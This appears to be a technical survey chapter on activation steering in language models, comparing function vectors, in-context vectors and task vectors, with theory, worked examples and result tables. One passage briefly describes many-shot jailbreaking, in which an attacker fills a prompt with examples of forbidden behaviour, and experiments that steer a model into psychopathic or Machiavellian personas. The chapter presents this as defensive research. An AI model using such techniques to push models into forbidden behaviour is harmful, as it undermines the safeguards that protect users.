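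An answer to a precise task counted as correct if its first word matched that of the right answer. For the behavioural tasks, one classifier judged whether the output was safe and another whether it was positive. Neither checked whether the output was a rewrite of the input. Liu and colleagues had put the word "Paraphrase" in their prompts, but Brumley and colleagues left it out so that the vector alone would cause any change. Given a complaint about a car rental company, one steered model replied "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!", which counts as a success by this measure even though few people would call it a paraphrase.

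The main measure of fluency was generation entropy, which is higher when the output's two-word and three-word sequences are more varied. Repetitive text scores low, and a single repeated word would score zero. The measure detects repetition, the most common failure in steered text, but nonsense with varied wording would still score well.

The comparison somewhat favored in-context vectors. Brumley and colleagues tried many strengths and numbers of demonstrations for these vectors and reported the best result for each task. For function vectors, they kept Todd and colleagues' settings of 20 heads and insertion at layer 11 of 32, because changing the strength had produced incoherent text. A win for function vectors is therefore more convincing than a win for in-context vectors.

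### Results on the two kinds of task

Function vectors scored much higher than in-context vectors on all four precise tasks, both with no demonstrations in the prompt and with three shuffled ones. The paper gives exact scores only for capitalising. Without steering, the model capitalised 28.8% of words correctly. The function vector raised this to 97.1% and the best in-context vector to 66.5%, and neither reduced fluency much. With no demonstrations in the prompt, in-context vectors also clearly outperformed the unsteered model across the precise tasks, so they carried some information about each task.

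The order reversed on the behavioural tasks. These are the exact scores that the paper reports:

| | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, safe outputs (%) | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 |
| Detoxification, generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment, positive outputs (%) | 23.8 | 15.4 | 86.5 |
| Sentiment, generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

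The function vector pushed sentiment the wrong way, from 23.8% positive to 15.4%. It seems to have made detoxification worse too, but that score has an uncertainty of 33 points in either direction, so the drop may mean little. (The paper labels the detoxification results as coming from the base version of Llama 2 7B, while the caption names Pythia 6.9B.)

This table overstates how well in-context vectors performed. Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with an entropy above 2.0, and kept a vector in the comparison if at least 60% of its outputs passed that threshold. The 86.5% score could therefore exclude up to 40% of the outputs. They also built these vectors from demonstrations in a format that steered strongly but badly damaged the text. Their main results use another format, which steered somewhat less strongly but produced more fluent text. In-context vectors still beat function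 vectors on both tasks.

### Why function vectors did badly on behaviour

Todd and colleagues' method assumes that a few attention heads carry the task. Brumley and colleagues checked this by adding up the causal indirect effects of the 20 strongest heads for each task. The total was high for country capitals, where the function vector worked well, and low for detoxification, where it did not. Across tasks, the total correlated strongly with the function vector's success. Brumley and colleagues concluded that a few heads probably don't control broad behaviours.

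Six tasks are few for a correlation, and the way head effects are measured may account for part of it. The measure corrupts the demonstrations by shuffling their answers. This works for antonyms, but if every answer is a positive review, the shuffled prompt still demonstrates positive sentiment, and the heads that carry it have little to restore. The measure also tracks the probability of one right answer, while a toxic sentence has many acceptable rewrites. We should therefore expect low scores on these tasks even if a few heads do carry the behaviour.

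There is some evidence that steering vectors can work on datasets other than the one they were made from. *CausalDetox* (2026) selects attention heads by their causal effect on toxicity and steers only those. Vectors made from one dataset of toxic text also detoxified outputs on two others.

Brumley and colleagues also tested adding the vectors at different layers. Moving the function vector from layer 11 to the middle of the model improved average performance on the behavioural tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%, but the same changes worsened performance on the precise tasks. Function vectors evidently did contain some information about tone, but adding them at the standard layer, which Todd and colleagues had chosen for short factual and linguistic tasks, made poor use of it. Some of the gap on behavioural tasks is therefore due to the choice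 of layers. In-context vectors showed no such trade-off and always did worse when added at fewer layers.

### Small changes to the demonstrations

In-context vectors were very sensitive to how the demonstrations were written. For capitalising, Brumley and colleagues first followed Liu and colleagues' procedure closely, with five pairs of a bad and a good example. The resulting vector scored 25.9%, slightly below the unsteered model. They then wrote each pair as the same question with two answers, the right one and a random string of one to five words. The subtraction largely cancelled the question and layout that both halves shared, and the score rose to 66.5%.

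On the behavioural tasks, the same question-and-answer format could leave the model unable to write, even at low strengths. One output was just blank lines and the label "A:", repeated. The vector had apparently encoded the layout of the demonstrations along with their tone. Returning to plain sentence pairs fixed most of this. The two kinds of task therefore needed different formats, and a user with a new task would have to find the right one by trial and error.

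Both the format and the choice of examples mattered. Vectors made from different sets of sentiment pairs had very different effects, even with the same number of pairs and the same steering strength.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the earlier comparison, suggest a reason in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and the vectors often pointed in different directions. Steering was more effective when the differences between paired activations pointed the same way. If these differences point in many directions, no single vector represents them well, and a small change in the examples can produce quite a different vector. Researchers can check how closely the differences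 align before steering, which takes less work than testing every format.

### Loss of fluency and transfer to ordinary sentences

At their best settings, both kinds of vector usually had only minor effects on fluency. But in-context vectors often needed a high strength to have a visible effect, and at too high a strength the text broke down. The strength at which this happened varied widely between tasks, so Brumley and colleagues could not recommend one strength for all of them. Function vectors also began to make fluency collapse on the behavioural tasks when they were added at more than two layers, which limits the gain from using several.

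Newer research on other steering methods has found the same pattern. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the effect of steering levelled off as its strength rose, while repetition and perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) grew sharply worse. The paper's method avoids much of this damage by shrinking each steered activation back to its original length, limiting how far it can move along the steering vector and penalising repetition. Together these changes cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by roughly a factor of three. Brumley and colleagues used in-context vectors without these protections.

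How much steering harms fluency also depends on the model. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers against toxicity with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler features. Nearly all of GPT-2's outputs were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above, while Google's newer Gemma model mostly stayed fluent as its toxicity fell substantially. Scores from Llama 2 may therefore exaggerate the harm to fluency in newer models, but steering can still make text much less coherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for prompted text.

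Brumley and colleagues also tested the precise tasks in ordinary sentences, using vectors built from question-and-answer prompts. Accuracy fell for both methods, but function vectors still did considerably better than the unsteered model on every task. In-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks and had almost none on others. Function vectors also retain some of the format of their source prompts. Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors extracted from Spanish prompts pushed models towards French words almost as strongly as those extracted from French prompts.

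### Newer models and more tasks

Brumley and colleagues warned that six tasks and essentially one model were too few to settle the question. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication on precise tasks. It tests both methods on four newer models, with each vector built from eight demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two of its tasks. Without steering or demonstrations, every model scored below 2% on both.

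| Model | Translation, function vector | Translation, in-context vector | Upper case, function vector | Upper case, in-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 0.0 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1 | 1.6 | 50.8 | 0.0 |

With the eight demonstrations in the prompt, the models scored 66% to 71% on translation and 100% on upper case. Function vectors again did better than in-context vectors, but their results were uneven, and they failed completely on translation in Qwen3-4B. In-context vectors did almost nothing, much worse than in the earlier comparison, and tuning their strength on the translation task didn't help. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the problem is adding the same vector at every token, since different positions in a prompt play different roles. The way the demonstrations were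 written could also be part of the explanation, given how much the capitalising score had depended on format.

Their study had no behavioural tasks, so the behavioural half of the original finding rests on less evidence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* supports it indirectly, because steering there worked well for abstract dispositions such as personality traits and badly for precise formatting and for playing public figures. But beating function vectors on tone is weak evidence for in-context vectors, because the function vectors' settings were unsuited to that task. Im and Li's results suggest trying a plain difference in means before an in-context vector to change a model's disposition.

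Function vectors could probably have performed better too. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested them on 11 tasks with short answers in up to 36 models. With settings close to the original ones, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five demonstrations. Searching over the strength and the number of heads raised that share to 52%, though this figure is optimistic because they took the best result for each combination. Strength was thus worth tuning after all, at least in some models. The assumption that a few heads are enough also failed in some cases, even for precise tasks. In Mistral 7B, the vector for country capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model.

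*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives reason to doubt the explanation Brumley and colleagues suggested for why in-context vectors struggle with precise tasks, which was that a single direction in the whole residual stream is unlikely to isolate such a fine mechanism. Nadaf's vectors also came from the whole residual stream, with no selection of heads. Each was the difference in means between prompts with and without demonstrations, added at one layer and only at the last token. With these vectors, six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families formed past tenses with 82% to 98% accuracy. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the right antonym 74% of the time and the right capital city 67% of the time. Accuracy on capitalisation was 41% to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models, but only 3% to 9% in Mistral.

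These tests were easier in that every prompt named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector did not have to supply all of it. Accuracy without steering predicted accuracy with steering well, which suggests that the vectors mostly strengthened abilities the model was already using. Nadaf also reported the best result over all layers and strengths. Even so, a direction taken from the whole residual stream can clearly help with precise tasks. In-context vectors may therefore be weak because they use the principal direction, or because it is added everywhere, rather than because they are not limited to particular heads.

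## When one vector cannot stand in for the examples

Many of the failures so far came from choices a researcher could change, such as the layer, the strength or the wording of the demonstrations. For some tasks, though, a single vector may not work however carefully someone builds it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of what a task vector is, and the theory predicts which tasks these are.

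### A task vector as one merged demonstration

According to the linear combination conjecture, a task vector works like a single demonstration that is a weighted sum of the original ones. For "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", the vector would act like one pair whose input is a mixture of "hot", "up" and "day", and whose output is a mixture of "cold", "down" and "night" in the same proportions.

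The argument uses a linear transformer, a simplified model whose attention leaves out the step that turns attention scores into proportions. This makes it possible to work out on paper what the model computes. In the training task, each prompt has its own hidden matrix W, and its demonstrations are pairs of vectors (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each y equals Wx. To predict y for a new x, the model has to estimate W from the pairs.

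Earlier research had shown that the best single attention layer for this job uses the following estimate, apart from a scale factor:

W' = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Here yxᵀ is the matrix made by multiplying every entry of y by every entry of x. Multiplying W' by a new input gives a sum of the demonstrated answers, each weighted by how closely its own input resembles the new one.

Dong and colleagues put an empty token between each x and its y to play the part of the arrow. They then looked for weights at which the training loss is flat, since training can come to rest there. At the ones they found, the first layer joins each x to its y, and at each arrow it also forms a weighted sum of all the pairs:

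x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

The task vector consists of x̄ and ȳ. In a prompt with no demonstrations, it gives the later layers only one pair to learn from, so their estimate is W' = ȳx̄ᵀ. The proof doesn't guarantee that training reaches these weights, but small linear transformers did develop the predicted pattern when trained.

### Rank and two-way pairings

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix ȳx̄ᵀ has rank one because its output is always a multiple of ȳ. A sum over n separate demonstrations can have rank up to n.

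Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, the vector for "a" is (1, 0) and the vector for "A" is (0, 1). The demonstrations are "a → A" and "A → a". Kept separate, they give

W' = [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon divides the rows. This matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0), as it should. Its outputs can point in two directions, so its rank is two. Now merge the demonstrations with a weight of ½ each. Both x̄ and ȳ become (½, ½), and every entry of ȳx̄ᵀ is ¼. This matrix turns "a" into (¼, ¼), and it does the same to "A". The merged pair still contains both letters but no longer shows which one goes with which.

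Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If a rank-one matrix W takes x to y and y back to x, then x and y are both outputs of W. All of W's outputs lie on one line, so y = kx for some number k. Then Wx = kx, and Wy = kWx = k²x. Since Wy must equal x, k is either 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore map two items to each other only if they are identical or exact opposites.

Dong and colleagues use the term "bijection task" for a task that mixes a mapping with its reverse. They predicted that task vectors would fail on such tasks, except on copying, where y = x, and perhaps on antonyms, if the vectors of opposite words are roughly each other's negatives.

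### Tests on language models

They tested the prediction on Llama 7B with ten demonstrations per prompt, patching in task vectors as Hendel and colleagues had done. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the eight pairings.

| Pairing | Forward, examples | Forward, vector | Reverse, examples | Reverse, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
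| English and French | 83 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 94 | 89 | 76 | 51 |

Across all eight two-way tasks, the vector scored 19 to 45 percentage points below the demonstrations. On the one-way versions, the gap was 14 points or less, with one exception. The two predicted exceptions, copying and antonyms, also held up. The vector scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% for the demonstrations. Some two-way tasks were hard for the model even with demonstrations, but letter case was not. On that task, the model with the vector usually produced the right letter but got its case wrong about half the time.

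The failures are convincing, but the explanation by rank can't be literally true of Llama. A rank-one matrix maps every input to the same output, apart from its size and sign. If each letter had its own independent direction, such a matrix couldn't even capitalise letters, a task on which the vector scored 91%. The model presumably learned the alphabet in training, so the vector only has to indicate which conversion to apply. For the two-way task, it would have to indicate "whichever conversion fits this input", and an average of "make upper case" and "make lower case" doesn't do that. This reading also explains the success on antonyms without assuming that "happy" is the negative of "sad", because giving the opposite of a word is one familiar task that works in both directions.

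Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, wrote prompts that mixed demonstrations of several tasks, such as naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in capital letters. The models spread their probability over several of the correct answers, and a weighted average of the separate task vectors reproduced this effect. The spread does no harm when any of the answers will do, but in case switching each input has only one right answer, so a model that divides its probability evenly will be wrong half the time.

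*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (2026) reports that the limit also applies to trained vectors, not just extracted ones. It concludes that a fixed representation can replace a rule in the prompt, but that pairings have to stay there.

The other half of the conjecture, that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, has better support. Wang and colleagues had found that a sum of single-demonstration vectors closely matches a function vector. Dong and colleagues traced information through a language model and found that it reached the last arrow in the prompt from the answers of all the demonstrations, just before the layer where task vectors worked best.

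However, a task vector can be more effective than a single ordinary demonstration. In Llama 13B, the vector with no demonstrations in the prompt scored higher on four of five groups of tasks, including 85% against 56% on grammatical tasks. That makes sense if the vector merges ten examples into one pair that shows the task more clearly than any one of them.

### Injecting several vectors

If one merged demonstration holds too little information, an obvious remedy is to supply more. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, counting the one after the query. Dong and colleagues extracted five task vectors from five separate prompts and used them to overwrite the activation at every arrow. The original method overwrites only the activation at the last arrow.

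The gains were small. On two-way tasks, Llama 13B scored 67.2% with four ordinary demonstrations, 70.4% with one vector added and 72.5% with all five vectors. Pythia 12B scored 57.9%, 59.4% and 60.3%. The likely reason is that only the last arrow comes after the whole prompt, so the later layers rely mostly on the information at that position. In the earlier conflict experiment by Hendel and colleagues, changing the last arrow alone was usually enough to switch the task.

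The remedy also uses many demonstrations for what it achieves. Task vectors were meant to replace demonstrations in the prompt, but the remedy still needs them there, and the five vectors here came from fifty more. For a two-way pairing, putting more examples in the prompt is simpler.

### When training produces a task vector

Dong and colleagues found that the linear transformer performed equally well with and without arrow tokens, so task vectors did not improve its performance. The vectors helped only when training deleted tokens at random, because they then served as spare copies of the lost demonstrations. This raises the question of whether ordinary training reliably produces task vectors.

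Yang, Lin and colleagues (*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025) studied this by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. In the main task, each prompt had a hidden list of six weights, and the answer to each input was the weighted sum of its six numbers. A three-layer model learned to predict the answers from demonstrations. When the team copied an activation from a prompt with demonstrations into one without, the model's average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. A task vector had formed, though it worked slightly less well than the demonstrations.

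It formed only under certain conditions:

- **Prompt format.** Each answer had to follow its input directly. With an arrow-like token between them, the team found no sign of a task vector.
- **Depth.** The vector was clearest in models with three to five layers. In deeper models the information was spread over several layers, and in an eight-layer model the vector did hardly better than guessing.
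- **Number of demonstrations.** In some settings the vector was clearest at around the fourth demonstration and faded as more followed.

The result on format is hard to reconcile with the linear theory, in which task vectors form at the arrows. Yang and colleagues suggest that large language models have already learned from their training text what an arrow means and summarise the task at that position, whereas for a small new model the arrow starts with no meaning. The two studies also used different kinds of attention and treated word order differently, so the disagreement may have several causes.

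The eight-layer result matters most here because it shows that a model can learn in context without encoding the task in a single vector. That model performed the task well from demonstrations. When extraction fails on a large model, the reason may also be that no single vector encodes the task.

Yang and colleagues then made the vector part of the training objective:

loss = error with demonstrations + error with only the vector

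For the second term, the model answers a new query with no demonstrations, using an activation taken from a layer chosen in advance. With this objective, the vector did nearly as well as demonstrations, provided the chosen layer was in the middle of the model or later. Learning from demonstrations did not get worse, and it often became more robust, for example when some of the demonstrated answers were random or the task changed partway through the prompt. The models were tiny and the data synthetic, so we don't yet know whether the extra term would help in training a full-sized language model.

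### Learning how much each head should count

A cheaper option is to leave the model alone and train only the recipe for the vector. Todd and colleagues' function vector gives every selected attention head a weight of one and all other heads a weight of zero. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, learn a weight ω for every head instead, and build a separate vector for each layer ℓ:

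v_ℓ = Σ ω_j ā_j, summed over the heads j in layer ℓ

As before, ā_j is the average output of head j for the task. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, so there are 448 weights to learn, one per head, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training prompts have shuffled answers, so the information about the task has to come from the vector.

The table shows GPT-J's accuracy in per cent, with no demonstrations in the prompt, on five of the fifteen tasks.

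| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Task vector | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2.3 | 35.2 | 46.4 | 29.6 | 53.5 |
| English to French | 0.0 | 23.4 | 40.2 | 25.4 | 53.5 |
| Product to company | 0.0 | 29.3 | 43.0 | 28.7 | 66.4 |
| Person to occupation | 0.0 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 8.1 | 36.3 |
| Sentiment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 10.9 |

The learned weights gave the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons, including those with five demonstrations in the prompt. In 19 of them, the lead over every other method was larger than chance would explain.

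The comparison is uneven because the learned weights needed 10,000 examples and about 120,000 training steps per task, whereas a function vector takes little more than a hundred examples. Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that the training can be slow and needs a lot of data. Their results are better read as evidence of how much a sum of head outputs can do than as a practical way to use fewer demonstrations.

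In the same results, in-context vectors did better than function vectors on 14 of the 15 tasks without demonstrations. Most of these were precise tasks, on which Brumley and colleagues would have expected function vectors to do better. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to in-context vectors having a different vector for each layer, as their own method does. But the in-context vectors that Xiong, Sinha and colleagues tested in 2026 also had one for each layer, and they scored close to zero. Which method does better on precise tasks evidently depends on the model and the details of the setup.

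Saglam and colleagues also tested the methods on small versions of GPT-2 trained to infer numerical functions from demonstrations. They gave the models longer prompts than those used in training, which makes their predictions much worse. Function vectors helped somewhat on linear functions, in-context vectors increased the errors, and the 96 learned weights kept performance close to its level on prompts of normal length. Adjusting about 196,000 of the model's own parameters with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, brought no notable improvement.

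### The same task in another format

So far we have assumed that each task has one vector. If the vector depends on how the prompt presents the task, a user may need a separate one for each way of asking.

Function vectors depend on the type of question. As described earlier, Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven different relations. Most of a function vector's direction thus reflects the type of question, and a small part distinguishes one relation from another, such as antonyms from plurals.

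The function-vector heads seem to be the same across prompt formats, but their output changes with the format. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from prompts in one format into prompts in another, they found the same function-vector heads as before.

The alternative, the concept vector, varies less with format, but it can't replace demonstrations, since it had almost no effect on prompts without them. It worked when the prompt contained examples of both the relation and a competing one, so it seems to strengthen a task already present in the prompt rather than introduce one.

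### Vectors from instructions

An instruction is a more drastic change of presentation, because it describes the task without showing it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the function-vector method to prompts such as "Map a country to its capital city". (Stolfo and colleagues also derive vectors from instructions, but for constraints on the output.)

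An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the team replaced it with three kinds of uninformative text: random tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages of ordinary prose, and instructions for other tasks. They otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' procedure, keeping the top 20 heads. They tested about 50 simple tasks, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

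In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came largely from different attention heads than the demonstration vectors. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter models and only four in the 8-billion-parameter models. The demonstration heads also had stronger individual effects, which suggests that interpreting an instruction is distributed more widely across the model.

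Davidson and colleagues built hybrid vectors by choosing attention heads with one kind of prompt, either instructions or demonstrations, and recording those heads' outputs on the other. Hybrids did worse than ordinary vectors, but in most cases the loss was smaller when they chose the heads with instructions and recorded the outputs on demonstrations. Heads that matter for instructions therefore play some part in learning from demonstrations, more than heads that matter for demonstrations do in following instructions.

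Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy above what either achieved alone. Part of the gain came from stronger steering, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models and tests. The vectors may also carry different information, which would help explain why prompts that combine instructions with examples work well, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from stronger steering.

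Instruction vectors depended much more on a model's later training than demonstration vectors did. In the OLMo 2 family, which has a public version from each training stage, instruction vectors became more effective after training on example responses and again after training on human preferences. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. Vectors from finished models also worked in several of the untuned base models, sometimes almost as well as in the finished model. Evidently, the base models could carry out the tasks once they had the vector but lacked a reliable way to get from the instruction to the task.

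Davidson and colleagues note that a common representation might still exist where their method can't detect it. Even if it does, a function vector made from examples captures only part of how the model would handle the same request in words, so anyone watching a single set of heads to see which task a model is performing would miss some cases.

### Examples and steering as shifts in one belief

Demonstrations and steering vectors can act through different parts of a model and still affect its behaviour in the same way. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe both as changing the probability that the model in effect assigns to a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist".

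Their account uses Bayes' rule. The odds of a concept after seeing some evidence equal its prior odds, those before the evidence, multiplied by a factor for how well the evidence fits. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Demonstrations are the evidence. A steering vector shifts the prior, because it pushes the same way whatever the prompt contains. The full equation is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

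Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of demonstrations. The constant b is the model's starting belief, and it is negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids. The constants a and γ set how much steering and demonstrations count. The exponent is below one, so each further demonstration adds less than the one before. The probability of the behaviour is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

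The steering term is a multiple of m because the log odds of a concept are assumed to depend linearly on the activation. Under this assumption, moving the activation m steps along the concept's direction adds the same amount to the log odds from any starting point.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

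With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 6² = 36 demonstrations to reach a 50% probability of the behaviour. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4² = 16. At 16 demonstrations, the probability is 12% without steering, 50% with it and 88% with steering twice as strong. Near the crossover, a small change in the prompt or the steering strength can therefore change behaviour abruptly. The equation also implies that a steering vector doesn't replace a fixed number of demonstrations. This one replaces 20 here but would replace fewer if the model were already close to switching.

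Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic and convinced that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after showing it up to 128 demonstrations of answers that fitted the persona. They steered with a difference in means. They fitted the equation's four constants using some steering strengths, then predicted behaviour at the strengths they had left out. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and predicted crossover points correlated with actual ones at 0.97.

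Correlations this high are weaker evidence than they seem, because an S-shaped curve with four adjustable constants will fit most smooth S-shaped data. The better evidence is that steering shifted the learning curve as simple addition requires. The same rise came after fewer demonstrations with positive steering and after more with negative steering. This relationship can help developers defend against many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of forbidden behaviour, by letting them estimate how many examples an attack would need.

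The equation holds only within limits. The pattern broke down under very strong steering, as the linear assumption would predict once activations leave their normal range. In some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The equation describes averages over many prompts and gives little information about any single prompt. It also does not explain the team's finding that vectors built from prompts with several demonstrations were weaker than vectors of equal length built from a single question.

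All five personas were also choices between a concept and its absence. This is the easiest case for steering, because a belief about two options is a single number, which one direction can raise or lower. Case switching requires the model to choose different conversions for different inputs, and shifting one belief by the same amount for every input can't do that. Another test, which swapped the meanings of sentiment labels, did use an arbitrary pairing and gave similar results, but the demonstrations in those prompts could supply the pairing, so the vector didn't have to encode it alone.

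## Steering a model to obey format, length and word constraints

A single vector fails at case switching because different inputs need opposite changes. Most constraints don't have this problem. "Use only lower-case letters" requires the same change whether the answer is a recipe or a history essay, so one vector might enforce it for every input. Stolfo and colleagues tested this on constraints of format, length and wording. Steering worked well for some, such as lower case. For others, such as ending the answer with a user-specified sentence, it helped only when the prompt also stated the constraint.

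### From a written instruction to a vector

Each vector comes from pairs of prompts, in which one is a plain request, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and the other is the same request with a constraint added, such as that the output must be valid JSON. Stolfo and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and took the difference in means between the prompts with the constraint and those without it.

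In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, the activations at this position contained a lot of information about some constraints. They were more similar for two prompts on different subjects that both asked for an answer in Urdu than for two prompts that made the same request but differed in whether they asked for Urdu. The effect was weaker when the constraint was to put the answer in quotation marks.

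The requests came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint. Its prompts often mix several constraints into the request, so it has no ready-made pairs of the same request with and without a single constraint. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the constraints from each prompt and then add them back one at a time. They dropped every combination of request and constraint that appeared in the test, which left about 450 examples for each format constraint.

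### The rule that sets the strength

Most steering methods multiply the vector by one fixed number. For format constraints, Stolfo and colleagues instead calculated the strength from the activation that they were about to change. They first scaled the difference in means v to length one, which gives a direction u:

u = v / ‖v‖

The product x·u, found by multiplying the matching entries of x and u and adding up the results, measures how far an activation x extends in that direction. They computed this for every prompt that contained the instruction and took the average, z̄. When the model processes a new prompt, the strength at each token is

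c = z̄ − x·u

and the model continues from x + cu. The new activation extends exactly as far along u as the average prompt with the instruction, because u·u = 1 and so

(x + cu)·u = x·u + c = z̄

Suppose v = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Let z̄ be 10. A token with activation (2, 7, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along u, so c is 10 − 2 = 8. Adding 8u = (4.8, 0, 6.4) gives (6.8, 7, 7.4), which has a component of 10 along u, as intended. The middle entry doesn't change because u is zero there.

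If the prompt already contains the instruction, x·u is probably close to z̄ and the push is small. For x·u = 9, c is 1. For x·u = 12, c is −2, so the rule moves the activation back along u. The method falls between the two ways of inserting a task vector or function vector, because it overwrites the activation's component along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

Stolfo and colleagues steered at every token position, at a single layer, because earlier research found that models follow instructions less closely as their answers get longer. But z̄ comes only from the last token of the prompt. The activation midway through an answer may normally have a different component along u, even when the model is obeying the instruction, and the rule would still force that component to z̄.

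### Choosing a layer

For each constraint, Stolfo and colleagues tried a range of layers on held-out prompts and kept the one with the highest compliance. If two layers tied, they took the earlier one. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they didn't steer for that constraint.

They also rejected any layer at which steering produced text with very low perplexity under GPT-2. High perplexity is the usual sign of a problem in steered text, but text that repeats the same phrase is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. The check mattered for a constraint that asks for an answer in several numbered sections, because steering Phi-3 at some layers appeared to improve compliance but filled the output with repetition.

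The layer selection used only eight held-out prompts for each format constraint, so one extra success raised a layer's score by 12.5 percentage points. With so much noise and many layers to compare, the best layer may have scored highest by chance.

### Models, test prompts and scores

Stolfo and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 or 2024. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, while a base model has only learned to predict text. The format test used the 163 IFEval prompts about the output's form, including its language. The word test used 203 prompts, of which 86 required a particular word and 117 forbade one. For the length test, they wrote their own limits because IFEval has few, worded in many different ways.

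They ran each test with and without the instruction in the prompt. A program checked compliance using IFEval's "loose" score, which allows small deviations such as an introductory line before the formatted answer. They called a gain significant only if the probability of it arising by chance was less than 1%.

A bad answer can easily satisfy a constraint, so they also measured quality. For each request, GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer would contain. For example, an essay on Martin Van Buren's presidency should describe the political and economic climate of the time. GPT-4o then answered these questions for each response, and the quality score is the share of "yes" answers. They didn't show GPT-4o the constraint, so the score measures only how well the response dealt with the original request.

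### Format constraints

Without a written instruction, the unsteered models met about 10% of the format constraints by chance, for example when a short reply contained no commas. Steering raised compliance to about 30%, and the gain was significant in all four models.

The 30% is an average over constraints that behaved very differently. The table shows in how many of the four models Stolfo and colleagues found a layer that improved compliance on the held-out prompts, but not how large the improvement was.

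| Constraint | Models improved, no written instruction | Models improved, with written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| All lower case | 4 | 3 |
| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| Some words in capitals | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted passages | 4 | 3 |
| Number of bullet points | 4 | 3 |
| Whole answer in quotation marks | 3 | 3 |
| JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Title in double angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
| Several numbered sections | 0 | 3 |
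| Required closing sentence | 0 | 3 |
| One of three fixed answers | 0 | 0 |

Without a written instruction, steering did not help at any layer in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and constraint. The model ran unsteered on those prompts, but they still counted towards the 30%. But in Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, steering alone produced all-capital and all-lower-case answers more reliably than a written instruction did.

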